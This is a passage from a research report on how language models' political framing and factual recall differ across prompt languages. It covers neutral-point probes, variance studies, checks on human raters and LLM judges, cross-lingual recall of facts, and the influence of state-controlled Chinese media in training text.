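3. A simple classifier, the probe, learns to distinguish that cell's passages for the position from those against it.
4. The probe estimates the probability p that each neutral passage belongs with the passages for the position. The passage's score is 2p − 1, so it runs from −1 (against) to +1 (for).
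5. The researchers repeat this with two more embedding models, put the results on a common scale and average them over the ten neutral passages.

If p averages 0.60 in English and 0.35 in Thai, the scores before rescaling are +0.2 and −0.3, so in English the model's neutral text is closer to its case for the position than it is in Thai. Nobody has to translate the replies or decide which side is left-wing.

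The drawback is that each language is scored on its own scale. If a model writes a half-hearted case against immigration in English and a fierce one in Japanese, its neutral passages can get different scores even if they are exact translations. This is a real concern in the study's data. The models hedged their arguments against a position more than their arguments for it in all 16 languages, but the difference ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale.

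Some of the "against" positions are also odd. On healthcare, the model had to oppose "medical services", which hardly anyone does, so a text halfway between the cases for and against is not obviously neutral.

### Eleven models in sixteen languages

Amayuelas and colleagues applied this measure to 11 models from nine developers in five countries, using 16 prompt languages and 14 topics ranging from democracy to public transport. This gave 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, and about 74,000 passages. They then calculated how much of the variance in the scores (how widely the scores spread around their average) came from each possible source.

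| Source of variation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language alone | 1.0% |
| Language combined with topic | 6.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| All terms involving the model | 1.4% |

The researchers call everything outside the first row systematic variance, which makes up 12% of the total. The two language rows account for 62% of the systematic variance, about five times the model terms' 12%. So on average, changing the prompt language moved the neutral point more than changing the model did.

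Both effects are small compared with the 88% of the variation that lies within cells. The ten neutral prompts in a cell differed in genre, in the aspect of the topic they mentioned and in small words such as "about" or "regarding". The spread remained almost as large when the researchers removed the randomness in token choice for five of the models, so that randomness can't explain much of it. They attribute the spread to the wording of the prompts, but genre, aspect and the small words together explained only 6% of the variation within cells, so it is unclear which features of the wording matter. Because replies vary so much within a cell, one reply is a very poor guide to a model's position in any language.

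No language leaned the same way on every topic. Compared with the average of all 16 languages, English passages were closer to the "for" side on democracy (+0.52) but closer to the "against" side on healthcare (−0.70). The widest gap was on democracy, between Arabic (+0.71) and Japanese (−0.96). Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart on public transport, with the gap in the same direction for all 11 models, but had nearly the same score on AI regulation.

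Thai answers came closest to a consistent lean: they were below average on 12 topics and almost exactly average on the other two. This does not make them left-wing or right-wing, because the "for" side includes both gender policies and national identity.

The researchers also graded 12,318 pairs of passages with Anthropic's even-handedness method, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and it rated the help for the "for" side as better 11.5 times as often as the help for the "against" side. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics for every model. The share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 69.2% for Aya Expanse 32B to 99.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the judge.

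The language pattern in the neutral passages was similar across models. The average pattern of any ten models had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the eleventh's, or about 0.9 after allowing for noise. One possible reason is that the models learned from similar text in each language. Another, which the researchers raise, is that all 11 models received the same translated phrases.

A Claude model translated each phrase once. If the Chinese translation of "urban mobility" sounds more attractive than the Portuguese one, every model might write more warmly about public transport in Chinese. In the table, that would count as an effect of language combined with topic, which is by far the largest systematic term.

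The researchers tested how much small changes in wording matter by replacing one perspective word with a synonym. This moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. The result makes it less likely that translation explains all of the difference between languages, but the researchers did not vary the translated topic or position. They acknowledge that only a second, independent translation could separate the effect of a language from that of the chosen words.

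### Studies that found smaller differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found very few differences in the political opinions models expressed in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They asked 15 models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which help voters find a party that shares their views. They kept the six models whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the wording changed.

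Across all issues together, no language differed significantly from English, but some did on individual issues. For instance, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection than answers in English.

Weeber and colleagues then trained two models to be more left-wing or more right-wing, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This suggests that the models did not hold a separate set of opinions for each language.

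In the Swiss study, the effect of language depended heavily on the model. Switzerland's government publishes information on each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave each model the official summary and told it to answer only yes or no. One of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 98% of the German questions, so the comparison covers the other eight.

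| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
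| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Language barely changed the answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude, but Llama answered yes to nearly everything in Italian, and Mistral answered mostly no in German and mostly yes in Romansh. Mistral also refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and its yes rate excludes those refusals. Counting them as noes would lower its Romansh yes rate to about 48%, still far above its German rate. The differences between the models' German and French answers did not match the differences in how German-speaking and French-speaking cantons had voted.

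The last column can mislead, because a model that almost always answers no will look consistent across languages regardless of what the proposals say. If the answers in the four languages were unrelated, all four would still agree about 61% of the time at Grok's yes rates, compared with about 12% at Qwen's. The same score of 83.3% is therefore much stronger evidence of consistency for Qwen than for Grok.

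GPT-5.4 may be consistent across languages partly because it memorized the referendum results. Its German answers matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, and a model that has memorized a result can repeat it in any language. Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in matches, but the later samples were small for some models, including Llama and Command A, which had only eight votes each.

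### What could reconcile the results

Weeber and colleagues found almost no overall effect of language but some effects on single issues. This agrees with the much larger study, in which language mattered mainly in combination with topic. But Weeber and colleagues found German and Spanish answers more favourable to environmental protection than English ones, whereas in the larger study's neutral passages on climate change, English scored higher (+0.28) than Spanish (+0.08) or German (−0.20).

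Different statistical methods explain part of the contrast with the Political Compass study. Gurgurov and colleagues repeated the same 62 propositions under different instructions, so even a modest language gap could stand out from the variation between runs. Weeber and colleagues compared whole groups of statements without matching each one to its translation, which is less sensitive than a paired test. If Spanish answers were slightly more favourable on every environmental statement, their test could miss it, because answers vary much more between statements than between languages.

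Larger models often showed more significant differences between languages on the Political Compass. On the social axis, the number of language pairs that differed significantly rose from 16 for Qwen 3 8B to 43 for Qwen 3 32B. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more distinct views in each language. But a larger model's answers may simply vary less within each language, which would make a gap of the same size easier to detect.

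Forcing a model to say yes or no can exaggerate small differences. Barmettler set the models to choose the most probable answer every time, so a model that puts the probability of "yes" at 51% in German and 49% in French would give opposite answers. This may help explain why Mistral Large was the least consistent model in the Swiss study even though language accounted for only 7.2% of the variation in its neutral passages, about the same as for GPT-5.4-mini (7.3%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.7%).

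The choice of languages and subjects probably matters too. Speakers of the Swiss languages share one political system, and the government supplied the same information in each language, whereas Russian and Ukrainian media describe a war from opposing sides. Smirnov and Barmettler both tested recent OpenAI models, so the subject and the task may do more than the developer to explain why one found a large contrast and the other almost none.

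A useful next experiment would be to give the same models the Swiss summaries, ask for both a vote and a neutral explanation, and repeat the test with a second translation. If the votes matched across languages but the explanations differed, much of the disagreement between studies would be due to whether they measured votes or explanations. If the explanations differed as much between two German translations as between German and French, translation would explain the apparent difference between languages.

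### Checking the raters in each language

A measured gap in framing is only as reliable as the people or programs that score the answers. The auditor should recruit at least two native speakers for each language, the minimum for measuring agreement, and hide from them which model wrote each answer and what result the auditor expects. Amayuelas and colleagues had two human raters for English, one each for Spanish, Greek and Russian, and none for the other 12 languages. Those 12 include Arabic and Japanese, the pair with the widest gap, so no person checked the scores for either language.

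On a scale with ordered steps, raters who choose +1 and +2 disagree less than raters who choose −2 and +2. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With the usual quadratic weights, a disagreement of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4, three as 9 and four as 16. The two English raters chose the same label for 62% of passages and were within one step of each other for 89.5%. Their weighted kappa was 0.60, compared with 0.44 when every disagreement counted equally. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that also works with more than two raters or with missing labels, was also 0.60.

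These raters also provide a check on the neutral point. The measure's scores for individual passages correlated with the human labels at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters' labels correlated with each other at 0.64. Averaging the scores by topic raised the correlation with the human averages to between 0.51 and 0.77. The measure is therefore usable for averages over many passages but not for judging a single answer.

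Raters can agree closely within each language and still use different standards across languages. To test for this, the auditor can have about 50 passages professionally translated into every language and mix them in with the models' answers. If the Turkish raters give these passages an average of +0.3 and the English raters give them 0, then about 0.3 points of any gap between Turkish and English come from the raters.

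A second check is blind translation, in which the auditor translates all the answers into one language, shuffles them and gives them to a single group of raters. Translating the English answers into another language and back gives them the same awkward phrasing as the others, so raters can't easily guess which are which. But translation can remove some of the slant. ChatGPT's Russian phrase for "ideological supervision" has Soviet overtones, according to Smirnov, but an English reader might see only dull administrative language. The auditor should therefore compare these ratings with those that native speakers gave the original answers. A gap between languages that appears in both sets of ratings is unlikely to come from the raters or the translation.

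LLM judges need the same checks in every language. In their 2025 joint test, the government AI safety institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compared a judge's decisions with those of human annotators. Vij and colleagues report that the two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. A judge can therefore do badly even in a language with plenty of text on the web, such as Japanese. These rates are not strictly comparable, because some languages had only part of the test. The Cantonese version, for instance, left out attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Those attempts caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages that included them.

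The exercise concerned harmful requests, but the judge's most common error could easily occur in a political audit. The judge often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A judge of framing might similarly be misled by an answer that promises to present both sides and then argues for one. The annotator for Cantonese also found that the judge did not account for regional context. Vij and colleagues recommend trying different judges, writing the judge's instructions in different languages, and having people review borderline replies.

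Using judges from several developers can expose faults that would go unnoticed with only one. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three judges on the same 2,419 pairs. Cohere's Command A rated its own passages 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did, and it apparently applied the scale for refusals in reverse. GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, and Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the pairs on which these two disagreed and agreed with Gemini on 11. GPT-5.4-mini had often accepted replies because they were long, even though they did not make the argument the user wanted. GPT-5 had made a similar mistake in Anthropic's test.

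The three judges nevertheless agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured. These findings are more trustworthy than the 14.5% figure, which depends on using Gemini as the judge.

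## Cause: facts that models recall in one language but not another

A reply can leave out a fact because the model favours one side, or because the model can't recall it in the language of the question. Suppose a user asks in English how many people the police killed during a protest in Kenya, and the model gives the correct number. When the user asks the same question in Swahili, the model writes only that there were clashes. The Swahili reply looks more favourable to the government, but the model could give it even if none of the Swahili training text favoured the government.

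### How much text each language has

Estimates of English's share of the web range from a fifth to a half, partly because researchers count different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates shares of web pages and puts English at 20% and Chinese at 19%. On the million most visited sites, the Chinese share is below 3%, so a developer who collects text mainly from popular sites would get little Chinese text.

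Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, when assembling training data. English accounts for 42.1% of its pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). Arabic accounts for 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of speakers.

The text that developers train on is often even more heavily English. About 90% of the pre-training corpus of Llama 2, an older Meta model, was in English. Few developers publish such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated them by having open-weight models generate 100,000 random texts each and identifying the languages. For Llama 2, the resulting ranking of languages was close to the published one. The estimates indicated that widely used models, including models designed to be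 multilingual, had learned from text with a much larger share of English than Common Crawl has.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a more varied corpus, which covers 1,811 languages and has about 40% of its text in languages other than English. But if the other 1,810 languages shared that 40% equally, each would make up only about 0.02% of the text.

A model's ability to answer a particular question depends on how many documents in the corpus state the answer. If no Swahili document names the winner of a Romanian by-election, a model can give the name in Swahili only by carrying it over from another language. If three do, the model could have learned the fact directly, but three may be too few for it to recall the fact reliably.

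### Accuracy and overlap

Besides accuracy in each language, researchers usually measure the overlap between two languages:

overlap(L₁, L₂) = facts correct in both languages ÷ facts correct in at least one

Suppose an auditor asks a model for ten facts about Turkish politics in English and in Turkish:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
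| English | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Turkish | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – |

Accuracy is 8 ÷ 10 = 80% in English and 5 ÷ 10 = 50% in Turkish. The model gets four facts right in both languages and nine in at least one, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 9 = 44%. Fact 9 might be the name of a district governor whom only Turkish newspapers mention. The model gets fact 10 wrong in both languages, so it doesn't affect the overlap, even if the two wrong answers match. Overlap is stricter than ordinary cross-lingual consistency, which would count those matching answers as agreement.

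Low accuracy in one language also limits the overlap. If the model's five correct Turkish answers were facts 1 to 5, it would have recalled all of them in English too, and the overlap would be 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%, which is Turkish accuracy divided by English accuracy (50% ÷ 80%). When every fact recalled in one language is also recalled in the other, the overlap provides no information beyond the two accuracy figures.

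### How facts enter a model during training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied when a model learns facts in different languages. They used OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers publish its training text and copies saved during training. The researchers tested these copies on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as which continent a country is in or where a person was born. They also counted how many training documents contained both names in each fact, for example "France" and "Paris".

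In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after 209 billion tokens of text and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion. Its accuracy levelled off much earlier and at a lower level in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but kept improving in French, Spanish and Catalan. Sharing a script with English seemed to matter more than being related to it. Accuracy stopped improving early in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, while it continued to improve in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses Latin letters. When the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too.

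The model was more likely to recall facts that appeared in more documents, whatever the language. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. In Russian, the model was almost always right about facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

Frequency is a much weaker guide to individual facts. Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cut-off in each language that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In Arabic, the model recalled only 210 of the 1,197 facts, and the cut-off correctly identified just one of them. This rule was right for 83% of facts overall, but predicting failure for every fact would have worked almost as well. Most facts appeared rarely or never in non-Latin scripts, which helps explain why the model failed so often in Arabic but not how it recalled the other 209 facts.

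The researchers attribute most of these successes to transfer from English. They found that the model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. Guessing may also have helped, since many of the successes involved continents or religions, which have few possible answers. For places of birth, which are much harder to guess, Arabic accuracy was close to zero.

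### Recalling a fact step by step

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A technique called the logit lens shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used it to follow factual questions through Llama 2 and a smaller model, BLOOM. Together with later work on names, their results suggest that a Chinese question about the capital of Canada goes through three steps:

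1. The model connects the Chinese name for Canada with what it has learned about the country, much of it from English text.
2. It identifies what the question is asking for, a capital, and retrieves Ottawa. The middle layers do this with representations that are largely the same whatever the language of the question. In Llama 2 they lean heavily towards English, while in BLOOM, whose training text was only 31% English, they mix several languages.
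3. The last few layers turn the answer into Chinese.

Llama 2's middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but at the last step the model produced the Chinese name for Toronto. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on average across wrong answers. The correct answer rose towards the top in the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it near the end.

The study used questions that the models answered correctly in English, so the models had already stored the facts. Its finding explains how a model can fail to recall a fact it has learned, but if the corpus contains no usable statement of the fact in any language, the model has nothing to retrieve at the second step.

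The type of mistake can hint at where recall went wrong. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) examined errors by a newer OLMo model. In every language, the most common errors were incoherent answers, such as a random number or the word "what". Beyond those, when the question used Latin script, the model often gave the right answer in the wrong language, for example "London" instead of the Spanish "Londres". In languages with other scripts, it more often answered in the right language but got the fact wrong, though Russian behaved more like the Latin-script languages. An audit that counted only accuracy would treat a wrong-language answer and a wrong fact as the same failure, although a Spanish speaker can easily understand "London".

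### Names and scripts

Recall can also fail at the first step, if the model doesn't connect a name with its equivalent in another language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They asked the models for each fact and also had them translate the names of its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris", in both directions between every pair of languages. The better a model translated the subject's name between two languages, the more its correct answers in those languages overlapped, with correlations above 0.7 in every model.

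Models usually had to be able to translate at least one of the names in a fact to recall it in both languages, but this often wasn't enough. When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time. Gemma 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, could translate at least one name in over 99% of cases but recalled the fact in both languages in only 64%.

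The researchers then added the English name in brackets after the original, so a Japanese question about France contained both the Japanese name and "France". Accuracy rose from 43% to 56% in OLMo 13B, which was trained mostly on English text, and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 12B. The rest of the question was unchanged, so some of the original errors must have come from how the models processed the name. Replacing the original name with the English one worked less well, and in the smallest OLMo model it reduced the overlap between languages from 0.27 to 0.24.

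An auditor could use the same method. If a model can't name a Thai minister's party when asked in Thai, but can when the minister's name is also written in Latin letters, it has learned the fact and the Thai spelling is probably the obstacle.

Shared spelling makes names easier to carry over between languages. "Bulgaria" is *Bulgària* in Catalan and *Bulgaristan* in Turkish, so the three forms can share tokens, while the Arabic name shares none with them. But in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found that a shared script isn't essential. They replaced the subject of English statements with its name in 52 other languages and checked whether the model's continuation changed. Differences in script had a large effect in two of the three types of model they tested and a smaller one in the third.

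How a tokenizer splits names may also affect a model's consistency across languages. Ai and colleagues give the example of "Tokyo" split into "To" and "Kyo", where "To" also occurs in unrelated words. A model with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens was slightly more consistent than a similar one with 250,000. The name of a provincial politician is much less likely than "Tokyo" to have its own token in any vocabulary.

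### Attempts to even out recall

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using Google Translate to put questions into English and the model's answers back into the original language, but average accuracy fell from 71% to 54% in Llama 2 and from 43% to 28% in BLOOM. Some of the drop may come from their scoring, which required the expected wording of a name and would reject a translator's alternative. A mathematical shortcut that skipped most of the error-prone final layers raised accuracy to 76% in Llama 2 and 52% in BLOOM. The shortcut requires access to the weights, so only the developer could apply it to a closed commercial model.

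Other methods change the model through further training. von Rad and colleagues compared four of them using PolyFact, a set of 58,807 facts in 12 languages taken from Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia. Each fact is a multiple-choice question with four options. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion weights, OLMo 2, which had learned mainly from English, and Qwen 2.5, which had seen more languages:

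- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO encourages it to give the same options similar probabilities in every language.
- CM-Align uses its English answers as a guide for the others.
- The researchers' own version of GRPO, a form of training by trial and reward, has the model answer in all 12 languages, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus if all 12 are correct.

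They also tested the models on a different set of facts, for which the models had to write the answers themselves. In this table, each cell gives OLMo first and Qwen second. The top row shows percentages before the extra training, and the other rows show changes in percentage points.

| | Multiple choice, nine larger languages | Correct in all 12 languages | Written answers, trained languages | Written answers, other languages |
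|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46.7 / 54.2 | 1.7 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 47.7 | 13.3 / 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning | +4.1 / +6.9 | +0.1 / +3.4 | +1.3 / +2.8 | −0.3 / +4.1 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +5.2 | +4.7 / +6.5 | +6.3 / −0.6 | +4.0 / +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +2.9 | +2.6 / +1.6 | +11.8 / +5.6 | +8.9 / +3.2 |
| GRPO | +2.7 / +5.2 | +0.2 / +2.4 | +8.4 / +9.4 | +5.9 / +8.2 |

No method did best on everything. Fine-tuning raised multiple-choice scores most but barely improved OLMo's written answers, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the format of the test. DCO increased the number of facts the models got right in all 12 languages but did not improve Qwen's written answers. CM-Align improved OLMo's written answers most, probably because English was a good guide for a model trained mainly on English, but it lowered both models' scores on a harder test of general knowledge.

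After GRPO, OLMo's written accuracy rose from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese and from 62.9% to about 74% in English, so the difference between the two languages grew from 53 to about 58 percentage points. Von Rad and colleagues describe this as narrowing the spread between languages, which is true of the ratio, because accuracy rose by more than half in Chinese and by 17% in English.

GRPO may also have taught the models to give names in English when answering in other languages. Wikidata often lists people, companies and places under their English names even in those languages, so the training sometimes rewarded an English answer. In French, questions whose answers were names made up 55% of the test but 76% of the cases where OLMo got worse. This is a concern for political questions because many of their answers are names of people, parties or places.

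Training a model on more text in a language can help it recall facts in that language, if there is enough text and it covers the right subjects. When von Rad and colleagues first trained their models on translated TED talks, the accuracy of written answers in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. The talks contained few of the facts in the test, and the training seems to have disrupted how the models write answers. But Takase and Honda found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training for Japanese scored 58.3 on a test of knowledge about Japan, up from 30.7.

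In one comparison of language models, scores on questions about Japan rose with the amount of computing used to train on Japanese text, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese rose with the total amount of training computing in any language. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on plenty of Japanese text, scored 52.0 on the questions about Japan, compared with 35.4 for a Qwen model more than ten times its size. These models differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that, without adding Thai text, a developer can improve a model's reasoning in Thai more easily than its knowledge of Thai local politics.

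### Local officials, protests and electoral rules

Political questions often concern facts that few documents state. The president of France is named in many documents in every major language, but the head of a Kenyan county may be named in only a few hundred, nearly all in English or Swahili. Election rules also change. If thousands of old pages give one registration deadline and a dozen new ones give another, a model that recalls frequent facts best will tend to give the old deadline.

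When recall fails, a model may admit that it doesn't know. Noels and colleagues counted some of these admissions as refusals, so poor recall can reduce answer availability as well as accuracy. But because post-training rewards helpful replies, a model may instead give a vague or false answer. Asked to name a county governor, for example, it may describe what county governors do or invent a plausible name. False answers can also result from training meant to make a model avoid a subject. A vague answer about a protest is especially easy to mistake for political bias, because omitting the death toll benefits the government whatever the reason for the omission.

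The studies of recall probably underestimate this problem. PolyFact includes only facts whose names Wikidata lists in enough of the 12 languages, which excludes most local officials. This also hides cases where the local language does better than English. For example, a district governor who appears only in the Turkish press would not be in the dataset, although a model might answer questions about that governor better in Turkish.

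Most of this evidence comes from encyclopedic facts and open models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which are much less capable than today's leading chatbots. Larger models may have smaller gaps. In the study of names, the smallest Gemma model recalled the fact in both languages in 35% of cases, and the largest did so in 64%. Ai and colleagues, however, found that larger models were generally not much more consistent. The two results are compatible because Ai and colleagues measured whether the output changed, regardless of whether it was correct. Neither result shows how a leading commercial model would handle a rarely mentioned fact.

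Two audits of political questions offer some evidence on commercial models. If GPT-5.4 was consistent across languages in the Swiss referendum study because it had memorized the results, it could use those facts even in Romansh, which has very little text on the web. In the audit of American voter questions by de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish answers were less complete than English ones even among replies without a linked source, which presumably relied more on what the model had learned in training. But most text about American voting rules is in English, so an audit of voting rules in Spain might find the opposite.

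## Cause: state-controlled media in the training text

Even when a model can state the relevant facts in a language, its answers in that language can favour a government because much of its training text does. Governments that control the press influence that text. Waight and colleagues reported six studies in *Nature* in May 2026 on whether this influence affects chatbots' answers. Five concern China, where researchers can trace news articles to government scripts, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

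### Adding praise and removing criticism

A government can change what a model learns by adding text to the web or removing it. Suppose that, without interference, 200 web pages would praise a president and 200 would criticise him. The government then has newspapers print praise that ends up on another 400 pages, and its censors take down 150 of the critical ones.

| | Favourable pages | Critical pages | Ratio |
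|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| Praise added | 600 | 200 | 3 to 1 |
| Criticism removed | 200 | 50 | 4 to 1 |
| Both | 600 | 50 | 12 to 1 |

The effects of repeating praise and removing criticism multiply. A developer who collects the remaining pages can search them for the repeated praise, but not for the criticism that was removed.

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department directs newspapers, including commercial ones, to print articles based on government scripts, so readers may not realise who wrote them. Chinese censors also remove text that might contradict these articles.

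State news also reaches training sets more easily than independent news. Independent newspapers have lost much of their income, and many now charge for access. Some are trying to keep AI companies from using their work, as the New York Times is doing in court. State-owned outlets have not faced the same financial pressure and often leave their articles free to read. The programs that gather training text from the web collect only the pages they can open, so state news can make up a larger share of a corpus than of the journalism people read.

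### State wording in an open corpus

Because companies rarely disclose their training text, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. They compared its about 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as scripted. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

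The researchers looked for shared sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their measure is

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in one document × sequences in the other)

They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. For example, if a script has 500 sequences, a web page has 2,000 and they share 200, the score is 200 ÷ √(500 × 2,000) = 0.2. A long page can therefore match if it includes two fifths of a script among other material. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and one judged that 86% involved copying, the other 95%.

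About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents containing one of nine political terms, such as the names of leaders or Party bodies, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the term. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

State text was about 12 times as common as text copied from Chinese Wikipedia, which the researchers found in 0.13% of the documents when they searched for it in the same way. They also note that the state-text matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts state text wherever it appears and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia.

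Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text.

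A match shows only shared wording, so an essay attacking a Party announcement would count if it quoted enough of it. But the search misses articles that journalists wrote in their own words to satisfy the censors, so Waight and colleagues think their figure is too low. The match rate was higher when they searched for articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of state television news, which the government influences less directly.

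### Phrases that commercial models can complete

To find out whether commercial models had learned from such text, the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the original:

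edit distance = characters to add, delete or replace ÷ length of the longer text

An ending counted as memorised if its distance was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could differ by up to seven characters. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. The web phrases included notices that many websites copy, such as the disclaimer that reprinting an article does not imply agreement with it.

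A model might complete a slogan correctly because only one ending makes sense. To check this, the researchers looked up how each phrase continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for just 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. Reducing the permitted distance from 0.4 to 0.2 roughly halved the share of state phrases that counted as memorised.

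The models also completed 37 of 6,499 three-sentence extracts from widely reprinted scripts, counting any extract that at least one model completed. Four models completed a report of Xi's condolences to Vladimir Putin after a plane caught fire in Moscow. Such messages follow a formula, so the models may have learned the wording from other condolences. Either way, they had probably seen official Chinese text, but only an experiment can show whether it affected their political answers.

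### Training a model on state news

Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, after removing those that resembled state-coordinated media

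The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave each copy the same instruction training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training.

After the first tenth of the training, which was 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answer to a question in Chinese was more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. No change would be 50%, so this was a rise of nearly 30 points. The rest of the training could add little more than 20 points, because the maximum is 100%. A small amount of scripted news can therefore greatly increase how often answers become more favourable.

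All three sets of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text, according to Waight and colleagues. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese after the full training, followed this order:

| Additional training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
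| General web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Other state news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

Not every answer fits the pattern. Asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on other state news mentioned unfair rules and government influence. The model trained on general web pages called the elections fair and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system.

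Training on scripted news also changed the model's answers in other languages, mostly those that share tokens with simplified Chinese. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, and was weaker in English. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the training did not just make the model more positive in general.

An anonymous referee objected that this experiment does not resemble commercial training. Companies mix state text with neutral and critical text, whereas the scripted-news model's additional training used almost only state text. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of the open corpus's text on sensitive subjects. They acknowledge that they also added the state news after all the other pre-training text, and that text added late probably influences a model more. The experiment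 therefore shows that state news can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted ChatGPT's.

The researchers found similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they translated the instruction training into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect on Llama 2. This suggests that post-training in the user's language can offset some of the slant from pre-training.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

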